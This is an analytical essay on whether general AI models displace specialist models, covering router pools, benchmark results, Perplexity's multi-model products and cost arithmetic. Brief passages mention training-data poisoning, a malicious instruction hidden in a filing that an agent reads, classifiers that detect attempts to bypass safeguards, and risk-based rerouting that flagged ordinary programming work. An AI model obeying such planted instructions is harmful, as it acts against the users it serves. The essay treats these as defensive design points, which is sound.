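If general models absorb specialists, router pools should consist mainly of general models in several sizes from a few suppliers. The specialists should usually be smaller and cheaper than the general models in the pool, and most should have started as general models themselves. Pools in which expensive specialists outperform equally expensive general models in the specialists' fields would count against the view, as would good specialists that developers had trained from scratch for a small fraction of the cost of a general model.

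The view also implies that benchmark scores in different fields should mostly rise together as models get bigger, with few reversals in the rankings. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), on an earlier model from the same series as Intern-S2, makes the strongest form of the argument, claiming that general and specialized abilities reinforce each other. Its developers compared their large general model with Biology-Instruction, a specialist trained on the same underlying data. On a protein fluorescence task, the general model scored 78.14 and the specialist scored 2.57. But the general model was also much larger, and the developers had rewritten its biology data in more fluent language, so the result doesn't show how much of the gap came from breadth.

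If this view is right, specialist products should quickly lose their lead in quality as new versions of general models catch up. *ELBench* (2026) reports this for education. Two models with extra training for teaching scored below general models without it, and ordinary updates to general models had closed or reversed the gap within months of the specialists' release. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), four science models averaged 25.0% and 24 general models averaged 37.3%, but the models differed in age and size, so these averages are weak evidence about specialization itself.

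*ELBench* also suggests that specialists might last longer in fields such as mathematics, code and clinical diagnosis, where answers are easy to check and training has a clear target. That is plausible, but a clear target helps general suppliers just as much. OpenAI's o1-ioi specialized in competitive programming, where answers are among the easiest to check, and a general model had overtaken it by February 2025.

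In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that today's general models are not general enough, because reinforcement learning on a few narrow tasks produces skills that fail outside the situations seen in training. They predict that developers will instead train on thousands of varied tasks and get models that adapt quickly to new ones. Their company builds such training tasks, so it would profit if they were right. If this broader training did not produce skills that carry over to new tasks, fine-tuning for each task would remain necessary, and the case for absorption would be much weaker.

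*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues the opposite. It holds that a system that does one thing can devote all its capacity to it, so whatever improves general models should improve specialists even more. The two positions differ on what happens over time, so if a specialist kept its lead in quality through several generations of general models, that would be strong evidence against Barnett's view.

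Barnett predicts that cheap specialists will win work on price, so finding one that does would not count against the view. This makes the view harder to refute than it first appears, and counting the specialists in a pool can't settle the dispute. Knowing which specialists would keep their work if prices were equal would be more informative.

### An update or a rejection

Barnett didn't think any of this refuted the AI services model, and wrote that its core might well be right but needed updating. In the comments, one reader recalled Drexler saying that the whole ecosystem of services could exist on one floor of a building at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Barnett agreed that the model had always been compatible with a few dominant developers, but thought general models made such concentration nearly certain.

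Another reader thought Barnett was conceding too much, because Drexler had described services that people could combine like tools or businesses, but by 2023 there were three big laboratories with three big models. Barnett replied that a general model can still do modular work, just as human assistants have general abilities but work within a division of labor.

The critic said that millions of different fine-tuned versions of the biggest models, held by different companies, would look like Drexler's forecast. In 2023 the critic saw this only among smaller models, such as the variants of Meta's Llama. By that standard, Drexler could be right about specialized models even if they all descended from three base models, so common ancestry alone isn't enough to decide between the two views.

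## The view that cost pressure produces an ecosystem of specialists

An AI agent is a model plus software that lets it use tools and work through a task in many steps. Specialized agents could multiply even if nearly all of them ran on the same few base models. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect roughly this in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), and they name Drexler's services model as a precedent. Most safety research assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, will arrive as a single system. Tomašev and colleagues think it may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that have complementary skills but are not generally intelligent individually.

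Tomašev and colleagues argue that a frontier model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. They expect this demand to produce countless specialized, fine-tuned agents, with progress coming largely from better routers to direct them. They think custom models might still cost slightly less even if frontier models became much cheaper. On this view, a router that sends easy requests to a cheap model is an early, crude version of the ecosystem they expect.

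How fast the ecosystem grows depends on how much it costs to pass work between agents. That cost falls with shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which gives models a common way to connect to tools and data. Tomašev and colleagues expect the network of agents to remain sparse if the cost stays high.

### A financial report with four agents

The main example in Tomašev and colleagues' paper is a financial analysis report. Agent A coordinates the work and asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specializes in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D runs code to analyze trends in the figures. Agent A then combines the results into a summary. According to the paper, the group can do financial analysis although no member can do it alone.

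But B differs from D mainly in having a search tool where D has a code tool. One general model could fill all four roles, and a single agent with all the tools might write the report by itself. Dividing the work still helps, because four agents can work in parallel and each needs less text in its context. But the example only shows that tools and roles can complement each other, and a router that chooses among models assigns neither tools nor roles.

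Tomašev and colleagues mention another source of specialization, the "scaffolding" around a model, which includes its instructions and the order of its steps. Scaffolding designed for one field can make an agent better in that field and worse in others. They also accept that the agents may be copies of one base model, and they count this as an advantage because copies are less likely to work against each other. Barnett's worry about inherited faults applies here too, since the copies may all make the same mistake, such as misreading a footnote.

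The patchwork also has to offer something a single model lacks. In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues pointed out that most models failed at software tasks that would take a person three hours. Gaps like this shrink as models improve, so the case for the patchwork has to depend more on economics over time.

### From cheaper to specialized

A buyer who finds the frontier model too expensive can buy a smaller general model. *CFAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of finance work in the construction industry, shows how much this can save. A full run of forty tasks, with five attempts at each, takes about 9.9 million input tokens and 0.3 million output tokens. Anthropic would charge about $57 for that many tokens with Opus 4.8, $35 with Sonnet 4.6 and $12 with Haiku 4.5. The run costs between $0.78 and $2.98 with open models, which, like Anthropic's, don't specialize in construction finance.

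Cheap general models may not be reliable enough, though. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest single-attempt success rate of three open models, at 67% of the tasks, but it succeeded on all five attempts for only 38%. An accounts department needs to get the same kind of payment right every time, so it would have a reason to buy a specialist that could do that.

It would also have to earn back the cost of making it. Suppose fine-tuning and testing a specialist costs K, the specialist then costs s per request, and the cheapest general model that does the work well enough costs g. The specialist breaks even after

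N = K / (g − s)

requests. Let K be $5,000 and s be $0.0003. If the small general model from the earlier price table is good enough, g is $0.0006 and the specialist breaks even after about 17 million requests. If the work needs the mid-level model, g is $0.006 and about 880,000 requests are enough. The frontier price doesn't enter into either calculation. Cost pressure therefore favors specialists mainly where a company has a great deal of uniform work that is slightly too hard for cheap general models, and each new generation of small general models takes some of that work away.

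Developers can also specialize the software around a model without changing the model itself. In a budget-approval task from *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026), a small model performed poorly when it had to plan all the steps and choose among many tools. Over 23 rounds, an automated optimizer moved the fragile parts of the work into prompts, filters and checks. The small model then matched a frontier model at 8% of the cost, with its parameters unchanged. Nambiar (2026), in *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, used a similar approach on a banking benchmark, adapting the instructions to each cheaper model and, in one setup, sending difficult situations to a larger one. The 7% figure excludes the developers' time, and the method requires a way to tell successful runs from failed ones. In both cases, cost pressure led developers to specialize the agent rather than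 the model.

Improving the software around a model may even save more than switching to a cheaper model. *The Harness Effect* (2026) compares six models from five vendors on business tasks. Switching from the most expensive model to the cheapest cut the cost per task by 36%, while keeping the same model and improving the software around it cut the cost by 33% to 61%. The choice of model still matters for performance. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), the gap in scores between the best and worst models was about five times the gap between the best and worst surrounding software, after adjusting for benchmark difficulty.

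Dividing work among agents also adds costs. Mane (2026), in *How to cut the cost of running AI agents*, cites an estimate that input tokens make up about 85% of the cost of a typical agent session. Mane explains that input costs so much because each step resends the model its instructions, the conversation so far and the latest results. A specialist saves money if it can work from a short extract, but if it needs the whole conversation, the customer pays for the same input twice.

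### Perplexity's claim that models are specializing

The AI search company Perplexity made the best-known commercial case for a many-model future in February 2026, when it launched Computer for subscribers paying $200 a month. Computer divides a request, such as planning a week in Japan with flights under $1,200, into subtasks and assigns each one to whichever of its 19 models Perplexity considers best for it. In an interview for *After months of quiet, Perplexity’s CEO steps into the OpenClaw moment* (Goldman, 2026), chief executive Aravind Srinivas compared this to building a team of people with different strengths.

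Perplexity gave the assignments of six models, which VentureBeat also reported. They differ from each other in several ways.

| Model | Work assigned | What separates it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coordination and coding | Kind of work |
| Gemini | In-depth research | Kind of work |
| GPT-5.2 | Recall from long texts, broad web search | Kind of work |
| Grok | Light tasks | Speed |
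| Nano Banana | Images | Medium |
| Veo 3.1 | Video | Medium |

The image and video models are specialists, but they don't compete with language models for the same requests. Grok gets light work that needs a quick answer, which is close to a price tier. The remaining three, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2, are general models from rival companies. Coding is the only part of their work that resembles a field of expertise, and no model on the list is assigned law or medicine.

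A Perplexity executive told reporters that models "are not commoditizing. They're specializing", and called Claude Opus 4.6 "a terrible writer" despite its skill at coding. Executives also said that marketing teams would do better with Gemini and engineers with Claude. If they are right, general models are not interchangeable, because their ranking reverses between tasks, as in pool B earlier. "Specializing" here means that general models have different strengths, so it would be evidence against the commodity view but not for narrow models.

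The company supported its claim with usage figures. In January 2025 two models handled more than 90% of the tasks that business customers ran on Perplexity, and by December no model handled more than 25%. This shift could also happen in a market of close substitutes, where customers have little reason to stay with one supplier. By Perplexity's count, a new frontier model came out every 17.5 days in 2025, and that alone would spread usage across more models. Executives also attributed part of the shift to Perplexity's own routing, so the figures partly reflect the company's opinion of the models.

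Srinivas told Goldman that more than half of the company's business users choose several models in a single workday. This is somewhat better evidence, because someone who thought one model was best at everything would have less reason to switch. But users may also switch to get a second opinion or a faster answer.

Perplexity has an interest in whether models specialize, because it sells the coordination of other companies' models and customers would need it less if one model did everything well. "The orchestration is the product," Srinivas said. "The model is a tool." He also wasn't worried about suppliers cutting off access, because he expected Perplexity to adapt and thought competition among models had never been stronger. That confidence makes more sense if the models can replace each other fairly easily than if each has strengths the others lack.

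### Perplexity's later systems

In the summer of 2026 Perplexity previewed a system for operating computers, built around GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. NeuronFeed's summary of a CNBC report gives little detail, but it describes price tiers, in which cheaper models do most of the work and the system calls stronger ones only when necessary. GLM-5.2 is a general-purpose model. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) records gains over GLM-5.2's predecessor on most of the tests in a wide-ranging index, with the largest in scientific reasoning. GLM-5.2 costs $1.40 per million input tokens, about a seventh of what OpenAI charges for GPT-6 Astra.

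OpenAI's September customer story, *Perplexity trusts GPT-6 Astra with end-to-end systems*, is also some evidence against the February claim. In it, Perplexity cofounder Johnny Ho describes using Astra to write communications, change software and monitor running systems, whereas executives had earlier said that writing and coding call for different models. The story is an advertisement for Astra and is about Perplexity's internal work, so it doesn't show that the company has stopped using many models in its products.

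In October Perplexity did start selling real specialists. EconoTimes' *Perplexity Sets Input Fees for Two Decision Models at $0.01 and $0.02* describes two small models that classify, route or score requests without writing prose. They cost $0.01 and $0.02 per million input tokens, and output is free. Even OpenAI's cheapest tier, GPT-6 Luna, costs five to ten times as much for input. DeepSeek had moved such decisions into its main model, but a separate decision model makes sense when nothing else has to read the text first. It can also run inside a router, where it would not appear among the models that answer requests.

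### Small models for repetitive work

The most detailed argument for small specialists comes from the chipmaker NVIDIA. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025) defines a small model as one that runs fast enough for a single user on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant roughly under 10 billion parameters. The paper observes that an agent seldom uses a general model's full range. Long prompts confine the model to a few repetitive jobs, such as filling in a form or calling a tool, so a small model fine-tuned for those jobs should be enough. The small model can also learn the one output format that the surrounding program accepts, which reduces errors.

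They also describe how to replace the large model with small ones. The developer records the agent's calls to the large model, removes personal data, groups similar calls and fine-tunes a small model for each group. Between 10,000 and 100,000 examples are usually enough, and the small model can learn by imitating the large one's answers. The developer then retrains the small models and the router as usage changes. Running an agent on a general model thus produces the data for training specialized models to replace it, which is perhaps the best reason to regard today's systems as an early stage of an ecosystem.

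Belcak and colleagues estimate how many calls small specialists could take over in three open-source agents: MetaGPT, which imitates a software company; Open Operator, which automates office workflows; and Cradle, which operates programs through their screens. They also estimate that serving a model with 7 billion parameters costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as serving one with 70 to 175 billion. The last two columns come from putting these numbers into the earlier formula for a router's savings, assuming that all calls are equally expensive.

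| Agent | Calls that small models could take over | Bill shrinks by, at a 10-fold cost difference | At a 30-fold difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Operator | 40% | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |
| MetaGPT | 60% | 2.2 times | 2.4 times |
| Cradle | 70% | 2.7 times | 3.1 times |

These savings are worth having but modest, because the remaining calls to the large model account for most of the cost. *Agentic AutoSurvey* (2025) says Belcak and colleagues showed that even a partial shift could cut costs by orders of magnitude, but with these shares, costs would fall by a factor of less than 3.4 even if the small models were free. The shares are also the researchers' judgments, which they didn't test by replacing any calls.

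In MetaGPT, the small models would get routine code and standard documents, and the large model would keep architecture and debugging. The division is similar in the other two agents, and in all three it follows difficulty much more than field. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey that takes up the NVIDIA argument, likewise makes small models the default and keeps large ones for the hardest cases. A small general model might do much of the routine work without fine-tuning. Most of the models that Belcak and colleagues cite to show what small models can do are general ones, including Microsoft's Phi and NVIDIA's own Nemotron-H. The clearest exception is Salesforce's xLAM-2-8B, which was built for calling tools.

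Belcak and colleagues take especially seriously the objection that a general model can serve many customers at once, while a specialist's server may stand idle. If a specialist costs a tenth as much per request at full load but is busy only 5% of the time, and the general model is busy 60% of the time, the specialist costs 1.2 times as much per request. They consider the question unsettled, and expect better scheduling software, such as NVIDIA's Dynamo, to reduce the problem. But a small general model is harder to compete with than a large one, because it has low running costs as well as many customers.

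Some companies do have enough traffic. According to the investment firm Activant Capital, fine-tuned models account for 95% of the tokens processed by Fireworks, a company that hosts open models. Fireworks says it handles 25 trillion tokens a day, about nine times as many as OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives customers access to many models but doesn't host fine-tuned ones. An ecosystem of specialists could therefore be growing where public router menus don't show it. But Fireworks attracts customers who want to fine-tune, so its share is weak evidence about the whole market. Fine-tuning a model to match a company's tone of voice also doesn't necessarily give it expertise in a field.

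In Sequoia Capital's *Own Your Intelligence*, another investor recalls that fine-tuning used to be a "treadmill" because the next frontier model could erase months of work. Sequoia thinks this has changed because open models now start close to the frontier. Better open models make good specialists cheaper to produce, but customers can also use those models without fine-tuning them.

### The case from safety and industry

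*A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) argues that specialization would be worthwhile even without the savings. Models with more parameters are harder to protect against leaks of private data and against poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data. Training on a wide mixture of web text makes the planted examples harder to find. However, the point about size also favors small general models. A specialist fine-tuned from a general model inherits whatever was in the original data, so only specialists trained from scratch on clean data get the full benefit.

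El-Mhamdi and colleagues' engineering argument is that when each part of a system has one well-defined job, engineers can test it separately and give it only the access it needs. In the financial-report example, the agent that reads filings could run without internet access, so a malicious instruction hidden in a filing could do less damage. This protection works just as well if all four agents run on the same model. They call a system general if outsiders can ask it to do many tasks, whatever is inside it, so a translation service built on an enormous general model counts as specialized. Much of their argument therefore supports Drexler's services claim but leaves the narrow-model claim open. They also admit that some jobs, including translation and drafting emails, are very hard to specify precisely.

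Proponents of this view borrow David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage from economics. Even if Portugal makes both wine and cloth more efficiently than England, both countries gain when each concentrates on what it does relatively best. A weaker AI system could likewise be useful beside a stronger one. But the two countries have separate workforces, whereas the same chips can often run either model. The owner of the chips will therefore compare how much computing time each model needs for an acceptable answer, and give the work to the weaker model only if it needs less.

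El-Mhamdi and colleagues also discuss a statistical result on the other side, Stein's paradox. Suppose someone wants to estimate p unrelated quantities and has one noisy measurement xᵢ of each, all with variance σ². The specialist's approach is to use each measurement by itself. If p is at least three, the estimates

(1 − (p − 2)σ² / (x₁² + … + xₚ²)) · xᵢ

have a smaller expected total squared error, whatever the true values are. Each estimate borrows from all the measurements, much as a general model learns from all fields. El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that the result ignores the cost of computation and assumes that all the data are safe to use. There is a further limit, which is that the guarantee covers only the total. The error on one particular quantity can increase, so a customer who cares about a single field might still prefer the specialist.

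Buyers may not pay for these safety benefits. Tomašev and colleagues warn that safety checks make agents slower and more expensive, which could put safer agents at a disadvantage. They propose certificates that would let safe agents charge more. Without a measure like this, cost pressure could favor cheap agents with broad access over carefully separated ones.

### What the view predicts

If cost pressure produces specialists, they should appear first in high-volume, repetitive work, and their share of that work should grow as agents make more calls. Router pools should gradually add fine-tuned models from many suppliers, with rules that match requests to models by field as well as by difficulty. A pool that kept replacing old general models with new ones in the same few tiers would count against the view, unless specialists were taking on more work elsewhere in the same products.

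Customers' response to price cuts tests this view more sharply than the existence of cheap specialists, which Barnett's view also allows for. Tomašev and colleagues expect custom models to keep a small price advantage even after frontier models become much cheaper. If so, specialists should keep most of their work when a general model of similar quality gets a price cut. If customers went back to general models each time, that would mean they had chosen specialists only for their lower price.

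The patchwork hypothesis makes the stronger prediction that a group of different models can do things that no single model can. One way to test this is to have two teams write the financial report with the same tools, instructions and budget. One team would consist of four copies of the best general model, and the other of four different models. If the hypothesis is right, the mixed team will write the better report.

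## What deployed routers and pipelines choose between

If Barnett is right, routers should choose among general models in a few sizes, while on the ecosystem view their pools should also include fine-tuned specialists. This is fairly easy to check because the companies that run routers usually document which models are in the pool and which signals determine each choice.

### Seven routers

OpenAI made routing widely known in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 with a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, mainly by how difficult the request was. Many users found the router opaque, according to the technology site The Decoder, and OpenAI has since removed most of it. In December 2025 it stopped switching models automatically for users on the free plan and the cheap Go plan, Gizmodo reported in *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*.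 In mid-2026 the "Instant" option could still pass complex questions to a reasoning model, but by October it no longer did so on the Plus and Pro plans.

According to OpenAI's current guide, *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, users set the thinking level themselves, and automatic thinking remains as a setting for business customers. GPT-6 Sol covers the levels from Instant to Extra High, and only the Pro level uses GPT-6 Astra. The old choice between two models has largely become a choice of how long one model should think. The free plan also shows that a router saves money only compared with sending everything to an expensive model, and that it raises the cost of serving users who would otherwise get the cheapest model.

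Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers the simplest design. *Understanding intelligent prompt routing in Amazon Bedrock* describes a router that chooses between exactly two models, which the customer picks from the same family, such as a small and a large Claude. The router predicts how well each would answer and uses the default model unless it predicts that the other would do better by a margin the customer sets. AWS warns that the router may choose poorly for specialized uses and can't learn from a customer's own results. The supported models listed all date from 2024, so the product doesn't seem to be a priority.

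Microsoft's *model-router* has the largest documented pool, with 43 models from seven developers, including 24 from OpenAI and ten from Anthropic. All of them are general models, and OpenAI's former coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, is absent. The router weighs a prompt's complexity against cost and performance. Microsoft recommends its "Quality" mode, which favors stronger models, for legal review and medical summaries.

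The Microsoft pool changes often. InfoQ's *Foundry Model Router Expands from Two Regions to 28* (2026) describes an August update that added Claude Opus 4.8 and the GPT-5.6 family and dropped four older models. Microsoft has since added GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models. So far, new general models have replaced old ones, which counts somewhat against the ecosystem view.

OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, has rebuilt its Auto Router twice in a year. OpenRouter's *Auto Router* describes the December 2025 version, which another company, NotDiamond, operated. The models it names, such as Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek 3.2, are all general-purpose. OpenRouter's *Model Routing Powered by Wisdom of the Market*, from August 2026, describes a version that sorted each prompt into one of about 30 task types, such as debugging or customer support. It then chose, within a price band, the model on which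 OpenRouter's customers had spent the most for that type of task in the previous week.

This August version came closest to routing by task among general models. If customers in one price band spend more on one model for debugging and on another for customer support, they apparently don't regard those models as interchangeable. However, spending also reflects habit and publicity, and a router that follows spending directs more of it to the models that already receive the most. In the current version, a small model rates eleven aspects of each request, including the kind of task, its difficulty and whether speed matters. The router combines these ratings with live prices and benchmark results to pick a model and an effort level.

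LiteLLM is software that companies run between their own applications and the model suppliers. In its *Auto Router*, the operator chooses the models for each tier and can include any model, including specialists. The automatic setup fills the tiers with models from one supplier's family, with Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra at the top. LiteLLM has described a classifier that labels requests by field as a possible add-on, which would give the router one more signal.

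Several routers serve only coding tools. OpenRouter's Auto Code runs on the same engine as its general router, with settings tuned for coding agents. Srivastava (2026), who works for a company that sells a competing product, describes two others in *Best LLM Routers In 2026*. With Pareto Code, the customer sets a minimum coding score and the router picks the cheapest model in the matching tier. Not Diamond Code chooses a model and an effort level at each step of a task, allowing for the cost of switching. In all three, the developer has already settled the field by choosing a coding router, so the remaining choice depends mostly on price and difficulty.

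HuggingChat Omni looked like the best example of routing by field. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, launched it in 2025 with more than 100 open models to choose from, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face launches Omni Chat, an AI router for open source models*. It chose models using Arch-Router, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that identifies a request's field and the action the user wants. The sample rules in Hugging Face's *LLM Router* sent programming requests to Qwen3-Coder, a model specialized for coding.

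Hugging Face has since dropped this method. Its *Chat UI documentation* now describes fixed rules that send messages with images to one model, messages that need outside tools to another, and everything else to a default. A legal question and a recipe request therefore go to the same model. The December 2025 version, Hugging Face's *Chat UI*, already had the rules for images and tools, so the change removed the routing by topic. Hugging Face may have wanted to avoid the delay and upkeep of a separate routing model, in which case the change is weak evidence about the quality of specialist models.

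| Router | Pool | Several suppliers? | What decides | Specialist models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | GPT models at several thinking levels | No | Mostly the user; difficulty for some business customers; risk | None |
| Amazon Bedrock | Two models of one family | No | Predicted quality of the answer | None |
| Microsoft Foundry | 43 models | Yes | Complexity, cost, performance | None |
| OpenRouter Auto | A changing selection | Yes | Kind of task, difficulty, speed, price | None among those named |
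| LiteLLM | The operator's choice | If the operator wants | Mostly difficulty | None in the ready-made tiers |
| Coding routers | Models that can write code | Usually | Difficulty, coding scores, price | None named |
| HuggingChat Omni | Open models | Yes | Images and tools; formerly topic | Formerly a coding model in the sample rules |

"Most" is justified for the pools that suppliers document. Every router in the table now chooses among general models by default, and the only field specialist was in a sample configuration that its maker has abandoned. The claim that routers choose only among price tiers is less accurate. It is true of Bedrock and LiteLLM's ready-made setups, and was true of the GPT-5 router, but OpenRouter also considers the kind of task, and Perplexity Computer assigns different kinds of work to general models from rival companies.

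"Most" also does not cover the routers that companies build for themselves. Much of the software for building them supports rules by field. For example, NVIDIA's *LLM Router* can route by the intent behind a request, and AMD's *LLM Router* includes a sample that sends code generation to one language model and summaries to another. An operator could use such a rule to send requests to a specialized medical model without anyone outside the company knowing. The suppliers' examples tend to be less specialized. For its *Model Router*, AnythingLLM suggests a reasoning model for mathematics, a fast multilingual model for translation and "your most capable model" for legal questions.

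### Whether choosing adds anything

LiteLLM has published unusually detailed tests of its router, which sorts requests into four levels: simple, medium, complex and reasoning. In one set of tests, the router sent simple requests to Claude Haiku 4.5, medium ones to Sonnet 5, and both complex and reasoning ones to Opus 5, so the four levels amounted to three price tiers. Per token, Haiku costs one fifth as much as Opus, and Sonnet costs three fifths as much. In these tests, the router scored each prompt's difficulty with a formula, without calling a model.

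LiteLLM applied this scheme to records of real conversations and compared the cost with sending everything to Opus 5. The last column below, calculated from the price ratios, gives the expected saving from assigning conversations at random in the same proportions.

| Traffic | Conversations | Haiku / Sonnet / Opus | Saving | Saving by lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | 12,000 | 76% / 14% / 10% | 64.9% | 66% |
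| Developer chat | 2,056 | 48% / 27% / 25% | 65.4% | 49% |
| Chat with code in the prompt | 993 | 13% / 34% / 53% | 20.0% | 24% |

On consumer chat the router saved slightly less than the lottery would have, so its 65% saving came almost entirely from using Haiku for three quarters of the conversations. This is consistent with good routing, since harder requests are often longer and a good router pays more for them. On developer chat the router saved more than the lottery would have, presumably because it sent many long conversations to cheap models. That is only a good thing if the answers were still good enough, and LiteLLM didn't measure answer quality on any of this traffic.

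LiteLLM's *Public Benchmarks* measured quality on 220 benchmark prompts, where the router kept 97.1% of Opus 5's pass rate and cut the cost by 40.4%. It also reports a saving of 51.1% over 272,876 requests in everyday use by more than 450 people. Of those requests, 95% never reached the most expensive tier.

Testing whether a router's choices themselves help requires keeping the mix of models constant and shuffling which model answers each prompt. LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark* does this with three of Google's Gemini models. Each model answered the same 300 prompts once, and every routing strategy drew its answers from that fixed set. A judge model from another supplier compared each strategy's answers with those of the flagship, the most expensive of the three. Ties counted as half a win, so a score of 50% means "as good as the flagship".

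LiteLLM tested a complexity router, which scores a prompt's difficulty with a formula, and a semantic router, which compares a prompt's meaning with labeled examples. A shuffled control sent each tier as many prompts as the complexity router had, but chose them at random.

| Strategy | Saving | Win rate against the flagship |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship for everything | 0% | 50.0% |
| Semantic router | 58.2% | 46.8% |
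| Cheapest model for everything | 97.4% | 43.7% |
| Complexity router | 58.3% | 41.5% |
| Shuffled control | 59.4% | 39.2% |

The complexity router beat its shuffled version by only 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.2 to 4.8, so its choices may have added nothing. It also did worse than using the cheapest model for everything. One reason is that the middle model cost 14 times as much as the cheapest and gave worse answers. Another is that the formula mostly detected the kind of prompt. By default, it sent 97% of code prompts to the middle tier and 97% of chat prompts to the cheapest. But the cheapest model was good enough for only half the chat prompts, compared with 90% of the reasoning problems.

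LiteLLM concludes that the semantic router's choices did add value, because it beat the shuffled control by 7.7 points. This comparison is misleading, since the control has the complexity router's mix, with many prompts going to the bad middle model. The semantic router sent 38% of prompts to the flagship and, judging by its bill, nearly all the rest to the cheapest model. A lottery with that mix would have an expected win rate of

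0.38 × 50 + 0.62 × 43.7 ≈ 46.1%

The semantic router scored 46.8%. About seven of the 7.7 points therefore came from avoiding the middle model, and less than one came from choosing which prompts to send to the flagship. The right control would have shuffled the semantic router's assignments. The test is also fairly noisy, because the judge's verdicts were inconsistent on 32% of pairs when LiteLLM reversed the order of the answers.

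The results were better on 21 command-line tasks. With a small language model as its classifier, the router solved 16 tasks for $14.34. Opus 5 alone also solved 16, for $19.74, while Sonnet alone solved 12 and Haiku alone solved 7. But the router solved between 13 and 16 with other classifiers or settings, and LiteLLM ran no shuffled control on these tasks, so it is unclear whether choosing between models helped.

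LiteLLM's savings, like those in pool A, did not depend on specialists. But in the tests, the complexity formula separated code from chat almost perfectly, even though it failed to tell hard prompts from easy ones. At least some fields therefore seem easy to recognize. If router makers had good specialists at attractive prices, they would have little trouble sending them the right requests, which counts somewhat in favor of Barnett's view.

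### Routing by risk

Some systems choose a model based on how dangerous a request might be. Every request to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 goes through automated checks, and Anthropic's next most capable model may answer those that are flagged. In August 2026, Anthropic still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, because the same knowledge can be used for medicine or weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that this made Fable unusable for professional biology research.

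OpenAI has done something similar with computer security. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, passed suspicious requests to GPT-5.2, which was less capable of cyberattacks. After repeated flags, it could reroute all of a user's requests. Users reported dozens of false alarms from ordinary programming work. On some plans, ChatGPT no longer switches models based on difficulty but can still switch for safety.

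Routing by risk depends on the field of a request, but it doesn't match the request to an expert. Anthropic sends virology questions to Opus 5 because that model is weaker at biology than Fable. Someone who saw only the logs might mistake Opus 5 for the biology specialist. The equal-price test avoids this mistake, since few biologists would choose the weaker model if both were available to them at the same price.

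Anthropic plans to give vetted biologists access to Fable's full abilities, and OpenAI has a similar program for security work. A product for "life sciences" or "cybersecurity" may therefore be a general model with fewer restrictions, in which case the customer is partly paying for permission. Such a product would be a poor example of specialization in Drexler's sense, because the general model already had the ability.

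### Components that no router chooses

A router's pool leaves out many of the models in a product. AWS's *Models at a glance* lists Amazon's own models for embeddings, speech, images and video, none of which AWS's router can select. A company that wants to search its documents by meaning picks an embedding model when it builds the search, and every document then goes through that model. Developers also choose in advance the model that recognizes speech at the start of a phone service, or the one that turns scanned pages into text, and every call or page goes through it.

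ChatGPT's voice mode combines a specialist and a generalist in a fixed arrangement. A voice model, GPT-Live, holds the conversation and calls a general model when it needs to search or reason through a harder question. The user chooses whether that general model is GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

Safety checks are another fixed component. Microsoft applies one content filter to everything that enters or leaves its router, whichever model answers. Anthropic's checks also run on every request. The vLLM Semantic Router, open software for companies that host their own models, uses a small classifier to detect both personal data and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, as Srivastava describes.

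Most of these components, like Perplexity's image and video models, don't compete with language models for the same work. Classifiers are better evidence about specialized AI services, because a general language model can do their job. DeepSeek moved this kind of classification into its main model, but several companies that make routers use a separate model for it. Microsoft trained a model specifically to pick other models, and routing was Arch-Router's only function.

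LiteLLM compared a decision model called Jev with Claude Haiku 4.5 at sorting 80 made-up requests into tiers, three times each. Jev matched the expected tier 95% of the time and Haiku 74%. Jev answered in about 127 milliseconds, compared with 688 for Haiku, and cost 96% less. The test is small, and nobody outside the project checked the expected answers. OpenRouter apparently uses Jev as well, since its records label the deciding stage "jev-router". A router can therefore be a specialist even if it chooses only among general models. Sorting requests is the kind of task that Belcak and colleagues would give to a small model.

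### Why a pool of general models is weak evidence

Because developers can send predictable work straight to a specialist, routers mostly get the mixed traffic that suits general models. Specialized models may therefore be common even if few appear in router pools.

Suppose a company makes a million model calls a month. Half are to read scanned invoices, and these go straight to a document-reading model. Another 300,000 are to sort support tickets by department, which a fine-tuned model does. The remaining 200,000 are to answer questions employees type into a chat window, and a router divides these among three general models. Specialized models handle 80% of the company's calls, although none of them are among the models the router chooses between.

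Specialists' share of spending can be very different from their share of calls. If each specialist call costs $0.0003 and the average routed call costs $0.006, the company spends $240 on specialists and $1,200 on general models. Specialists then handle four fifths of the calls but account for only a sixth of the spending. Both figures are correct, so Drexler's supporters could cite the share of calls and his critics the share of spending.

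Switching costs also help keep specialists out of pools. Suppliers charge less for text that a model has recently read, because they can cache the results. According to Srivastava, Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price to reuse stored text and 1.25 times the normal price to store it for five minutes. Switching to an equally priced model in the middle of a conversation therefore makes the earlier text cost 12.5 times as much as it would with the current model.

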